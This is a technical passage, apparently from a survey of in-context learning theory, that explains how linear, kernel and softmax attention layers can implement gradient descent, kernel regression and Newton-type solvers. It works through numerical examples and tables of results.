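Their networks used a γ of roughly 1 divided by the typical largest eigenvalue of a training batch, about three times the value in Vladymyrov and colleagues' proof. The larger γ evens out the curvature faster, because after one layer no eigenvalue exceeds 4/27 of the old maximum, compared with 4/9 in the proof. But it nearly erases any direction whose eigenvalue is close to that maximum.

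### Noise that varies between prompts

Lutz and colleagues also found the GD++ rule when half of their training prompts contained a little noise. But GD++ cannot adjust to the amount of noise, because its γ and η are fixed and its changes to the inputs ignore the labels, which carry the information about noise. This matters when some prompts are much noisier than others. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) had studied regression with mixed noise levels, and Vladymyrov and colleagues used a broader version of the problem to see what linear attention could learn.

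One study compared GD++ with networks whose weight matrices were either unrestricted or diagonal. A diagonal layer treats all input dimensions alike and has only four adjustable numbers. Two control the change to the inputs and the gradient step, as in GD++, and the other two let the noise affect the result.

One of these multiplies every label slot by 1 + c Σ_i y_i², where y_i is the current content of slot i and c is a trained number. After some gradient steps, the context slots hold residuals, and large residuals suggest a noisy prompt. If c is negative, the layer then shrinks its prediction, as ridge regression would. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to handle two known noise levels if the context is infinitely long. The first layer takes a gradient step and the second rescales. When the inputs are scaled so that XXᵀ approaches the identity, ridge regression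 multiplies the least-squares weights by 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 0.1 for σ = 3. The layers can produce any factor that is linear in σ², and 0.55 − 0.05σ² fits both cases. But at σ = 2 this formula gives 0.35 instead of 0.2, and at σ = 5 it gives −0.7, which reverses the sign of the prediction.

The remaining number, b, sets how much of y_i Σ_j y_j x_j the layer adds to each input x_i. If this change is small, it mainly multiplies the size of the next gradient step by 1 + b Σ_i r_i², where r_i is the residual of example i in the exact least-squares fit. When b is negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps, in line with the formula for the best single step.

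The 2024 experiments used 20 examples in ten dimensions and networks of up to seven layers. The table shows how far the loss exceeded that of ridge regression with the true noise level, which neither the networks nor the other methods were given.

| Method | σ anywhere from 0 to 5 | σ either 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GD++, seven layers | 0.344 | 0.222 |
| Diagonal matrices, seven layers | 0.047 | 0.018 |
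| Unrestricted matrices, seven layers | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| Ridge regression, one penalty for all prompts | 0.365 | 0.222 |
| Ridge regression, noise estimated from the prompt | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| Ridge regression, estimate tuned to the noise distribution | 0.049 | 0.021 |

GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with a single compromise penalty, and adding layers beyond the third hardly helped. The other networks kept improving with depth and adjusted to the noise in each prompt. They matched or beat the tuned ridge regression, although that method can invert matrices and they cannot. An iterative version of ridge regression with estimated noise took about 100 gradient steps to converge. The best possible predictor would average ridge solutions over the possible noise levels, weighted by how likely each is given the prompt. None of these baselines does this, so the comparison doesn't show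 how close the networks came to the optimum.

When σ was either 1 or 3, the unrestricted networks had lower loss than the diagonal ones, but they did worse on noise levels absent from training. As with the fixed matrix A, fitting the training distribution more closely made them less reliable outside it.

Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that in every linear network of this kind, whatever its weights, the query's label slot holds −wᵀx after any number of layers, for some vector w that depends only on the context. That dependence can be complicated, which is why the networks can adjust to noise, but the prediction is always a linear function of the query. The networks therefore cannot represent even a target as simple as the square of the input's first entry.

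## Softmax attention as gradient descent on functions

Linear attention is restricted to linear functions of the query, but the MLP and the softmax in a standard transformer could each remove this restriction. An MLP can replace each input with a list of features, and linear attention can then run gradient descent on a linear model of those features. The exponential in the softmax has a similar effect without listing the features explicitly. It turns the attention score into a kernel, a similarity function between inputs that equals a dot product in some feature space, so gradient descent adjusts a function instead of a weight matrix. However, the softmax also divides by the sum of these kernel values, which changes the algorithm.

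### Features from an MLP

Suppose an MLP turns every context token (x_i, y_i) into (m(x_i), y_i), and the query token (x, 0) into (m(x), 0). The layer from Proposition 1 then takes a gradient step on

(1/2N) Σ_i ‖W m(x_i) − y_i‖²,

because nothing in its proof depends on where the inputs came from. This is Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues. Starting from W = 0, the prediction after one step is

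(η/N) Σ_i y_i m(x_i)ᵀ m(x),

which is linear in the features m(x) but not in x. If one feature is the square of the input's first entry, the network can learn that square from the prompt. To take several steps, the network can use an MLP before the first attention layer only, so that the features stay the same while later layers update the labels.

In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues tested the idea on sine waves. Each prompt had 10 points from a curve y = a sin(x + ρ), with a random amplitude a between 0.1 and 5 and a random phase ρ between 0 and π. They trained an MLP followed by one layer of linear attention, and compared it with an MLP whose output layer takes one gradient step. The two models had almost the same loss and produced similar curves, before and after the update.

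The task suits the method well, since

a sin(x + ρ) = (a cos ρ) sin x + (a sin ρ) cos x.

Every curve is a linear function of the two features sin x and cos x, so the prompt only has to determine two coefficients. The average curve is about 1.6 cos x, so a good learner would start from a nonzero prediction, which the MLP can write into the query's label slot. The experiment also departs from Proposition 2 because its MLP read and changed the labels as well as the inputs.

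### Gradient descent on a function

The features affect the prediction only through the dot products m(x_i)ᵀ m(x). A kernel K(x, z) is a formula that gives such dot products directly, so a layer that can compute the kernel doesn't need the features themselves. For example, take K(x, z) = (xᵀz)² and inputs with two entries, a and b. Multiplying out the square shows that the matching features are a², √2 ab and b².

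Every kernel K has its own space of functions. Write K(·, z) for K as a function of its first argument with z held fixed. The space contains these functions, their weighted sums and the limits of such sums. For the squared dot product, the space consists of the weighted sums of a², ab and b². The function K(·, (1, 0)) is a², the target that linear attention could not represent.

The inner product of two functions in this space follows from the rule ⟨K(·, x), K(·, z)⟩ = K(x, z). It implies that

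⟨g, K(·, x)⟩ = g(x)

for every function g in the space, so evaluating g at x is the same as taking its inner product with K(·, x). This is enough to derive a gradient. Let the loss of a function f be

L(f) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

If f changes to f + t g, the loss initially changes at the rate

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) g(x_i) = ⟨Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) K(·, x_i), g⟩.

The sum inside the inner product is therefore the gradient, and a step of size r gives

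f_new = f + r Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(·, x_i).

Functional gradient descent updates a function by adding, for each example, a copy of K(·, x_i) multiplied by the example's residual. With K(x, z) = xᵀz, it reduces to gradient descent on the weights of a linear model.

### Kernels as attention scores

In *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) replace the dot product in linear attention with a kernel. The score of tokens i and j becomes K(x_i, x_j), and the rest of the construction stays the same. By their Proposition 1, a stack of such layers carries out functional gradient descent from f_0 = 0. After k layers, the label slot of context token j holds y_j − f_k(x_j), and the query's slot holds −f_k(x).

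The proof is the same induction as for linear layers. If the claim holds after k layers, the next one, with step size r_k, adds

−r_k Σ_i (y_i − f_k(x_i)) K(x_i, x_j) = −(f_(k+1)(x_j) − f_k(x_j))

to the slot of token j. A context slot then holds y_j − f_(k+1)(x_j), and the same addition turns the query's slot into −f_(k+1)(x). The function f_k may involve infinitely many features, but the network only ever holds information about its values at the N + 1 inputs in the prompt.

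Cheng and colleagues define each step as a direction of length one, multiplied by a step size. A layer with fixed weights can't rescale the gradient to length one for each prompt, so it takes the ordinary step derived above, which is longer when the residuals are larger.

A layer can combine several heads with different kernels, because their outputs add up and a sum of kernels is also a kernel. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the approach to operators, which map functions to functions.

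### What the softmax changes

The function exp(xᵀz) is a kernel. Its series 1 + xᵀz + (xᵀz)²/2 + … contains every power of the dot product, so its features include products of the input's entries of every degree. The softmax uses this kernel but divides it by its sum over the examples. With the same keys, queries and values as before, a softmax layer therefore computes

f_new(x) = f(x) + (r / Σ_m K(x, x_m)) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x, x_i).

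As Cheng and colleagues point out, this differs from the functional gradient step only by the factor in front. The effective step size now depends on the query and is smaller when many examples resemble it.

In the running example, the query is (1, 2).

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Dot product with the query | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential kernel | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.09 |
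| Softmax weight | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

With r = 1, the softmax layer predicts 2·0.090 − 0.245 + 0.665 = 0.60, while the linear layer predicts 1. The exponential kernel without the division gives 18.1 r, and repeated steps on this prompt diverge unless r stays below about 0.2.

Statisticians have known the one-layer formula since 1964 as kernel smoothing, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It predicts a weighted average of the labels, with larger weights for examples more similar to the query. The prediction therefore cannot lie outside the range of the labels, which is a serious handicap for linear regression. For the query (10, 0), the true answer is 20. The linear layer predicts 10, while the softmax layer splits its attention almost equally between examples 1 and 3 and predicts 1.5.

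The exponential kernel also favours long inputs. If all inputs have the same length, this effect disappears, and the softmax weights are those of the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2), which depends only on distance. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that smoothing describes a single layer but is too limited a view of deeper networks, where each layer works on the residuals from the previous one.

### Recovering the linear step with two heads

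In the 2022 experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, one softmax head trained on linear regression could not match a gradient step. Adding a second head brought the layer much closer. Their explanation is that exp(s) is close to 1 + s for small scores s, so each head returns an unwanted constant plus a linear part. If the second head uses scores of the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output, the constants cancel. This argument assumes that the softmax's divisor is constant, but the divisor also depends on the query.

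A first-order calculation shows what difference that makes. Let s_i = x_iᵀx be the scores and s̄ their mean, and multiply all scores by a small number ε. Then

softmax_i(ε s) ≈ (1/N) (1 + ε (s_i − s̄)),

where s̄ comes from the divisor. Subtracting a head with −ε in place of ε and dividing by 2ε gives the prediction

(1/N) Σ_i y_i (s_i − s̄) = (1/N) Σ_i y_i (x_iᵀx) − ȳ (x̄ᵀx),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the context inputs and labels. The first term on the right is the gradient step from zero with η = 1. The second is an error, which vanishes for every query only if the context inputs average to zero or the labels sum to zero. In the running example, ȳ = 2/3 and x̄ᵀx = 2, so the two heads predict 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. The implied weights are (5/9, −4/9), not (1, 0).

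*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and calls it "debiased" gradient descent. The formula also appeared in trained layers. Starting from random weights, the heads separated into two groups whose scores had equal strength and opposite sign. The two groups' contributions cancelled except for the linear part. The inputs had mean zero, so x̄ is close to zero for long prompts and the formula approaches the plain gradient step. Softmax layers also performed better than linear ones on prompts longer than those in training, because softmax automatically adjusts to the number of examples.

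When a single head's scores are small, its output is mostly the average label, so magnifying the small linear part also magnifies the random error in that average. But when the scores are large, a few examples get nearly all the weight. In He and colleagues' approximation of the training loss, the noise from one head whose scores are multiplied by c is proportional to exp(dc²)/c² in d dimensions. The minimum is e·d, at c = 1/√d. With two opposite heads, the corresponding term is sinh(dc²)/c², which falls to d as c approaches zero. One head therefore needs about e ≈ 2.7 times as many examples for the same error.

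With enough examples, even one softmax head can become linear. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention approaches linear attention as prompts get longer, if the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. This happens because reweighting Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ by exp(xᵀq) shifts their mean from zero to Σq. In the limit of an infinite prompt with labels W⋆x, the head returns W⋆Σq, which is linear in the query vector q even when the scores are large. But the prompt must then be far longer to come close to this limit.

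### One softmax layer on a classification task

Dragutinović and colleagues studied softmax attention on a task that linear attention handles badly. Each prompt had 100 examples on the unit sphere, 20 from each of five classes. Every class had a hidden direction, and each input belonged to the class with the nearest one. A kernel gradient step on the cross-entropy loss from zero gives the class scores (η/N) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x), by the same cancellation as in the linear case. A softmax layer instead gives each class a score of c times the share of attention that its examples receive. Only two numbers matter, c and the width of the kernel. (Later sections cover softmax constructions for logistic regression and value estimation.)

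In three and five dimensions, the trained layers matched this formula almost exactly. One three-dimensional layer had c = 7.15 and a kernel width of about 0.3. This value of c limits the probability of any class to 0.997, which is reached when all the attention goes to that class. In ten dimensions the match was slightly worse, and c was still growing when training stopped.

To find out why softmax did better than linear attention, Dragutinović and colleagues removed its two advantages, a well-chosen kernel width and a variable step size, one at a time. A softmax layer with a fixed, unsuitable width gained little from its variable step size. A kernel gradient step with a well-chosen width but a constant step size was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but had a higher loss because its confidence was poorly calibrated. Every class has the same number of examples, so examples are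 dense where several classes lie close together. A query there is hard to classify, yet its many neighbours produce large scores. Softmax divides by the sum of the kernel values, which reduces the step size there.

The good match with the formula doesn't show that the layer learned gradient descent rather than smoothing, because for a single layer that starts from zero, the formula is also a count of nearby examples in each class, weighted by similarity. Some training runs, more often those with few classes, produced a different solution, which attends to the examples furthest from the query and lowers the scores of their classes. This solution falls outside the kernel account because −exp(−xᵀz) is not a kernel.

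### Keys and values as two views of a token

The theorem of Ren and Liu mentioned earlier, which treats any softmax layer as a gradient step on its own keys and values, also rests on the exponential kernel. If φ is the kernel's feature map, the model is f(z) = W φ(z), and the layer's output for a token x is this model's prediction for W_Q x after one step on the loss

−(1/ηD) Σ_i (W_V x_i)ᵀ W φ(W_K x_i).

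Ren and Liu interpret this as representation learning. The key and the value are two views of the same token, and the gradient step moves the model's prediction from the key closer to the value. This resembles contrastive learning without negative examples, in which a network learns to give matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image. They use the comparison to suggest changes to the attention layer.

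D, which they call a constant, is a weak point in the analogy. The outputs match only if D equals the softmax's denominator, which differs for each query, so each query has its own loss.

### More layers and the best possible prediction

Kernel attention has a clear advantage when its kernel matches the data. Suppose the labels come from a Gaussian process, which means that they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and that the covariance of y_i and y_j is K(x_i, x_j). Similar inputs then tend to have similar labels. Let G be the matrix of kernel values between the examples, y the list of their labels, and k(x) the list of kernel values between the examples and the query. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

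k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ y.

Proposition 2 of Cheng and colleagues states that attention with the same kernel approaches this prediction as the number of layers grows. With a constant step size r, the residuals after l layers are (I − rG)^l y, and the prediction after L layers is

k(x)ᵀ r Σ_l (I − rG)^l y, summed from l = 0 to L − 1.

If r is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G, the sum converges to G⁻¹y/r, which gives the formula above. As in linear regression, the number of layers needed depends on the condition number, here that of G. The result also assumes labels without noise, because a very deep stack would fit any noise in them.

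Softmax layers converge to something else. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of G, which are the softmax's divisors for the examples. The residuals after l layers are now (I − rD⁻¹G)^l y, and the prediction approaches

k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ D y / Σ_m K(x, x_m).

This amounts to multiplying each label by its own divisor, running exact kernel regression on the results, and dividing the prediction by the query's divisor. The result matches the optimal prediction if all the divisors are equal, but not in general. The advantage is that the largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹G is always 1, so any r below 2 is stable on every prompt.

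| Layer type | Prediction for (1, 2) after one layer | Limit with many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, η = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential kernel, r = 0.1 | 1.81 | −1.72 |
| Softmax, r = 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

In the limit, all three methods fit the running example's three labels exactly, but their predictions for the query differ. The linear kernel gives the correct answer, 0, because the hidden function is linear. Three examples can't determine a more general function, so many functions fit them, and the one the network arrives at depends on the kernel.

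### Matched and mismatched attention in trained networks

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 with five-dimensional inputs. They generated labels from Gaussian processes with three similarity functions (the dot product, its positive part and its exponential), then trained networks that used each function as the attention score, as well as softmax networks. Among the non-softmax networks, the most accurate was generally the one whose score matched the function used to generate the labels. The positive part of the dot product isn't a true kernel, and on labels generated with it, even the matching network stayed well short of the optimum at every depth.

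The accuracy of softmax networks depended on depth and prompt length. On labels from the exponential kernel, three-layer softmax networks beat networks with the matching exponential score when the prompt had six or more examples. With 14 examples, the gap was very small at six or more layers. With six examples, networks with the exponential score were the most accurate at five or more layers. Cheng and colleagues conjectured that softmax needs fewer steps but makes poorer use of a small sample.

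The limits calculated above suggest a reason. One step size suits softmax on every prompt, which helps a shallow network. As layers are added, the networks with the exponential score approach the optimal prediction, but the softmax construction approaches a different prediction. Its error should be largest for short prompts, where the divisors vary most from input to input. The trained softmax networks may not have followed the construction exactly, because they could also adjust their other weights.

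Another experiment combined two heads, one with a linear score and one with an exponential score. The combination did as well as the better single head when the labels came from either kernel alone, and better than either head when they came from a mixture of the two kernels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a single network can predict nearly optimally without knowing the distribution in advance. However, they retrained the weights for each distribution, so only the architecture stayed the same.

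Cheng and colleagues also examined the trained weights of three-layer networks. When the layers cannot change the inputs, the construction with inputs rescaled to equal variance is a stationary point of the training loss. Most of the trained key and query matrices approached it, but a few stopped some distance away. When the layers could change the inputs, they did so by a simple rescaled rule like that of GD++. This evens out the curvature for linear attention. With nonlinear scores, it also changes the similarities between inputs from layer to layer, but Cheng and colleagues left open why that helps.

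### Exact kernel regression in a standard transformer

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, show how a transformer with ordinary softmax attention and MLPs can avoid the wrong limit. Their target is kernel ridge regression, which allows for noise. It predicts k(x)ᵀw, where the coefficients w solve

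(G + λI) w = y,

and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the labels come from a Gaussian process with noise of variance λ, this is the optimal prediction.

Each token stores its own coefficient w_i, starting from zero, and the network repeats the update

w ← w + r D⁻¹ (y − (G + λI) w).

Numerical analysts call this preconditioned Richardson iteration. The update stops changing w only when the bracket is zero, so dividing by D changes the intermediate values of w but not the solution. In the softmax stack above, however, the division became part of the function.

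Softmax attention with the coefficients as values computes D⁻¹Gw. The other terms, D⁻¹y and λD⁻¹w, involve only one token at a time, so an MLP can compute them given the divisor. The softmax doesn't output its divisor, but adding a dummy token with input zero provides a way to recover it. The attention weight from a token at x to the dummy is K(x, 0) divided by the sum of the kernel values. For a Gaussian kernel, K(x, 0) depends only on the length of x, so the MLP can compute the sum from this weight and x.

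For L iterations, the construction takes 2L + 5 blocks, each with an attention layer, an MLP or both. If the inputs and labels are bounded, the depth needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), and the MLP width in proportion to √(N/ε). In Yan and colleagues' numerical tests, dividing by the row sums allowed the same step size to work for short and long prompts but did not speed up convergence.

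They also trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Gaussian process regression, without building in any solver, and fitted a linear readout to each layer. From layer to layer, the predictions came closer to those of exact kernel ridge regression, and so did the network's implicit weights on the context labels. In networks with random weights, the implicit weights barely resembled the exact ones at any depth. This is good evidence that the trained networks refine their answer gradually. The evidence for this particular iteration is weak, because later layers generally matched later steps of all five classical solvers in the comparison. The last layers matched all five about equally well, since every solver converges to the same solution.

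## Newton-type and exact regression solvers

Gradient methods approach the least-squares solution in steps, but there is also a formula for it:

W = (Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ) (Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

This is ordinary least squares when λ = 0 and ridge regression when λ is positive. Attention can easily compute both sums. The inverse is harder, because linear attention can add and multiply but not divide. A network can build the inverse one example at a time, or start from a rough guess and improve it by repeated multiplication. Some recent language models instead contain a layer that calls a numerical solver.

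### Updating an inverse one example at a time

Each new example adds one outer product, x xᵀ, to the matrix that the network has to invert. If M is the inverse so far, the Sherman–Morrison formula of 1950 gives the next one:

M ← M − (M x)(M x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀ M x).

The only division is by a single number. The process starts from M = I/λ, the inverse of the penalty term alone. In the running example with λ = 1, the steps are as follows.

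| Examples included | M (first row; second row) | Weights | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 0); (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, 0); (0, 1/2) | (1, −1/2) | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (3/8, −1/8); (−1/8, 3/8) | (9/8, −3/8) | 3/8 |

The last row is the exact ridge solution. It is far from the hidden weights (2, −1) because the penalty is large for a dataset of only three examples. With λ = 0.01, the solution would be (1.98, −0.99).

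Akyürek and colleagues proved in 2022 that a constant number of standard transformer layers can carry out one such update. As in their gradient construction, each layer performs one simple operation, such as a copy or a product. They use the normalisation step for the division, since it divides a token's entries by their standard deviation. Their theorem covers the first example, and each further example requires the same sequence of layers again. At about ten layers per example, a prompt of 40 examples needs about 400 layers, regardless of the condition number.

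The construction also needs wide tokens, because a single token has to hold the whole matrix M and several intermediate results. Without position codes, the token has 3d² + 5d + 3 entries in d dimensions, which is 1,303 for d = 20, compared with 83 for their gradient step. The networks they trained in 2022 came close to ridge regression with a width of only 16 in 8 dimensions and 32 in 16 dimensions. M alone would have 64 and 256 entries in those cases, so the networks can't have stored a full inverse in one token.

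### Squaring the error

The Newton iteration for the inverse, which Schulz published in 1933, needs no division at all. It repeats the update

M ← 2M − M S M,

where S is the average of x_i x_iᵀ, as before. In a direction where S has the eigenvalue s and M has the eigenvalue m, the new value is m(2 − sm). The error 1 − sm then becomes

1 − 2sm + s²m² = (1 − sm)²,

so each iteration squares it.

If the iteration starts from M = ηI, the error after k iterations is

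I − S M_k = (I − ηS)^(2^k).

Multiplying B = (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ by M_k gives the same regression weights that gradient descent reaches from zero after 2^k steps of size η. This holds with or without label noise, because both methods multiply B by the same polynomial in S. With noiseless labels, both leave an error of W⋆(I − ηS)^(2^k).

For example, if the condition number is 4 and η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, each gradient step leaves 0.75 of the error in the flattest direction. Four Newton iterations match sixteen gradient steps and leave 0.75¹⁶, or about 1 per cent, of that error. In the running example with η = 1, the predictions approach the true answer of 0 as follows.

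| Newton iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent gradient steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Prediction for (1, 2) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.296 | 0.059 | 0.002 |

Reducing the error to a fraction ε takes about log₂ κ + log₂ ln(1/ε) iterations. While sm is small, each iteration only doubles m, so it takes about log₂ κ iterations to bring sm close to 1 in the flattest direction. After that, each iteration doubles the number of correct digits. For κ = 100 and an error of one per cent, nine iterations replace about 460 gradient steps.

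### How attention forms the products

A network doesn't have to store M in one token. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, let each token hold the pair (M x_i, x_i). The key and the value of token i are both M x_i, and the query vector of token j is x_j. Since M is symmetric, attention with a factor of 1/N returns

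(1/N) Σ_i M x_i (x_iᵀ M x_j) = M S M x_j.

The layer subtracts half of this from M x_j. The MLP then doubles the result to give (2M − MSM) x_j, so one layer performs one Newton iteration. In the running example with M = I, the first token holds x_1 = (1, 0). Its scores with the three examples are 1, 0 and 1, so the attention output is ((1, 0) + (1, 1))/3 = (2/3, 1/3). The new content is 2·(1, 0) − (2/3, 1/3) = (4/3, −1/3), which is the first column of 2I − S.

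Their theorem states that a transformer with k + 8 layers and a width proportional to d can compute the prediction given by k Newton iterations. Three layers set up the starting matrix, and five layers at the end multiply each M x_i by its label, add up the results and take the dot product with the query. The proof uses attention without a causal mask and replaces the softmax with max(0, a), so that two heads are needed to recover the plain dot product. The final layers compute products using the method of Akyürek and colleagues, which is only approximate if it relies on GeLU. In a 2023 experiment consistent with the theorem's width, 12-layer transformers could imitate exact least squares in 20 dimensions with a width of 32 or 64, but not with smaller widths.

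Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, use linear attention and spread the matrix's columns over the tokens. With all tokens side by side in one matrix, a head computes the product of the values, the transposed keys and the queries. One head can therefore compute −MSM, and a second can add another copy of M by using identity matrices as keys and queries. For a symmetric matrix, one layer with two heads and width 4d performs one iteration. The whole regression takes 3 + k layers of width 4d + 3. The extra layers form the matrix of the inputs' products and multiply its inverse by the query and the labels. Adding a multiple of the identity before the inversion gives ridge regression. This shorter network needs an unusual prompt that contains identity matrices as workspace and spreads the query over several tokens, with one entry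 in each.

Both constructions start from M = αS, where α is a small positive number, instead of a multiple of the identity. This matters when the prompt has fewer examples than dimensions. In a direction that no input covers, s is zero, so every iteration doubles m. If M starts from ηI, it therefore grows without limit. In exact arithmetic this would not affect the result, because B has no component in such directions, but rounding errors can prevent exact cancellation. If M starts from αS, it stays zero in those directions, and the result is the weights with the smallest norm that fit all the examples.

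The drawback is a slower start. With α equal to 1 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue, the slowest factor is 1 − 1/κ² instead of 1 − 1/κ, which roughly doubles the length of the first phase. For κ = 100 and one per cent error, the iteration count rises from 9 to 16. The value of α must also be less than twice this value. Fu and colleagues define α to be exactly at this limit, where the first iteration would set M to zero in the steepest direction, but their theorem only requires some positive α.

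The next table compares the layer counts for a prompt of 40 examples with κ = 100 and a target error of one per cent.

| Method | Layers | Layer count grows with | Entries per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one step size | 230 | κ | d + 1 |
| Gradient descent, Chebyshev step sizes | 27 | √κ | d + 1 |
| GD++ | 9 | log κ | d + 1 |
| Newton, Fu and colleagues | 24 | log κ | proportional to d |
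| Newton, Giannou and colleagues | 19 | log κ | 4d + 3 |
| Sherman–Morrison, Akyürek and colleagues | about 400 | number of examples | 3d² + 5d + 3 |

GD++ needs the fewest layers and the narrowest tokens, but it only evens out the curvature and never computes an inverse. It also makes fuller use of each layer. Giannou and colleagues point out that a linear attention layer can at most triple the highest power of the matrix, so two layers can reach the ninth power. Two Newton iterations from αS reach only the seventh. Two steps of a related third-order iteration, which cubes the error each time, reach the seventeenth, which is more than two linear attention layers can achieve.

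Lutz and colleagues connect the two approaches. Their task is to complete a matrix whose upper blocks are the context inputs A and the query inputs C, and whose lower blocks are the context labels B and the missing answers. If the full matrix has the same rank as A, the missing block is B A⁺ C, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. Besides regression, the task includes reconstructing a large kernel matrix from a few of its columns. The researchers relate the GD++ update to Newton's iteration and prove that the logarithmic dependence on the condition number holds for all of these problems. The trained step sizes were about 1.9 divided by the typical largest curvature, just below the stability limit of 2 divided by that curvature.

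### Newton's method for logistic regression

In least squares, S is the same for all weights, so one inversion solves the problem. Classification is harder because the curvature changes with the weights. Giannou and colleagues consider labels of 1 or −1 and the logistic loss

f(w) = (1/N) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i wᵀx_i)) + (μ/2) ‖w‖².

Let p_i be the probability that the current weights assign to the wrong label of example i. The gradient and the curvature matrix are

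∇f = −(1/N) Σ_i y_i p_i x_i + μw,

H = (1/N) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ + μI.

Newton's method for minimising a function then takes the step

w ← w − a H⁻¹ ∇f, with a = 2√μ / (2√μ + √(∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f)).

The factor a shortens the step far from the minimum, where a full Newton step could overshoot. In the construction, MLPs approximate the probabilities p_i, the products p_i(1 − p_i) x_i and the factor a. Linear attention forms the sums and inverts H with the iteration described above. The network runs one Newton method inside another, and has to repeat the inner one at every outer step because H changes.

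One outer step takes 11 + 2k layers, where k is at most 2 log κ + log log((1 + μ)³/(ε²μ²)), κ is the largest condition number of H and ε is the error allowed per step. If the inputs have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of H lie between μ and μ + 1/4, so κ is at most 3.5 when μ = 0.1. With that μ, ε = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, a step takes about 27 layers. After a fixed number of steps that depends on μ, the outer method also roughly squares its error at each step, until the error reaches the level of the approximation errors.

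The bound on the width is proportional to d(1 + μ)⁶/(ε⁴μ⁸), which for the same numbers is more than 10¹⁶ times d. (A second theorem in the paper gives a bound with even higher powers.) Much of this size comes from the square root in a, which turns a small error in its argument into a much larger error in the step. The theorem is therefore good evidence that depth is not the obstacle, but the network it describes is too wide to build. In the paper's 2024 experiments, with 26 examples in five dimensions, trained networks approximated the output of Newton's method with far fewer layers than the construction uses.

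### Ill-conditioned prompts and rounding errors

A prompt can be badly conditioned even if the inputs have no preferred direction. With 20 Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the condition number of S is typically several thousand, because some combination of the inputs is almost zero. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would then need tens of thousands of steps to reach an error of one per cent, while Newton's iteration, started from a multiple of the identity, needs about 15.

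Fu and colleagues tested a harder case in 2023. Each prompt had its own 20 random directions, half with variance 100 and half with variance 1, so no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, while 21 Newton iterations closely matched the output of a trained 12-layer transformer.

Rounding errors limit accuracy even when a solver converges quickly. As a rule of thumb, solving a linear system multiplies the relative rounding error by the condition number κ. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has a rounding error of up to 0.4 per cent. For κ = 100, this could grow to 40 per cent, whichever solver the network uses. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the error would be below 0.001 per cent. Newton's iteration corrects some earlier rounding errors because it multiplies M by S again at every step, but it cannot recover digits lost when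 S was rounded. A ridge penalty helps by raising the smallest eigenvalue, but it adds some bias to the weights.

Trained networks can also fail outside the range of their training data. In Giannou and colleagues' 2024 experiments, linear attention networks with up to six layers matched the target function for typical queries, but their outputs were no longer linear when one entry of the query was unusually large. This is probably because their attention has no mask, so the query also acts as an extra example. That would barely affect the result for typical queries but would distort it for extreme ones.

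### A regression solved at every token

The constructions above use ordinary layers to solve a regression. An alternative is to design a layer that solves one by definition. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, developed such a layer for language models. At each token, the Mesa layer finds the fast weights F that minimise

½ Σ_i c_i ‖v_i − F k_i‖² + ½ Σ_j Λ_j ‖F_j‖²,

where the sum over i runs over all tokens so far, F_j is the j-th column of F, and training sets the penalties Λ_j. The weights c_i decrease with age, so that old tokens gradually lose influence. The delta rule takes one gradient step on the latest token only, while this layer returns the exact minimum for the whole sequence.

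It does so without storing the sequence. The layer updates two matrices,

G_t = λ_t G_(t−1) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ,

H_t = λ_t H_(t−1) + β_t k_t k_tᵀ,

where λ_t controls the fading and β_t the write strength. The output is G_t (H_t + Λ)⁻¹ q_t, with the penalties on the diagonal of Λ. G_t is what linear attention with fading would write, so the layer amounts to linear attention with a corrected query vector. In the running example, linear attention would return 3 for the query (1, 2). If Λ is close to zero, the corrected query is (0, 1), and the output is the true answer, 0.

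The delta rule could not store both the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) in one pass. The Mesa layer returns both values when the penalty Λ is close to zero. With Λ = 0.25, the lowest setting allowed in the language models, it returns 4.95 and 8.02.

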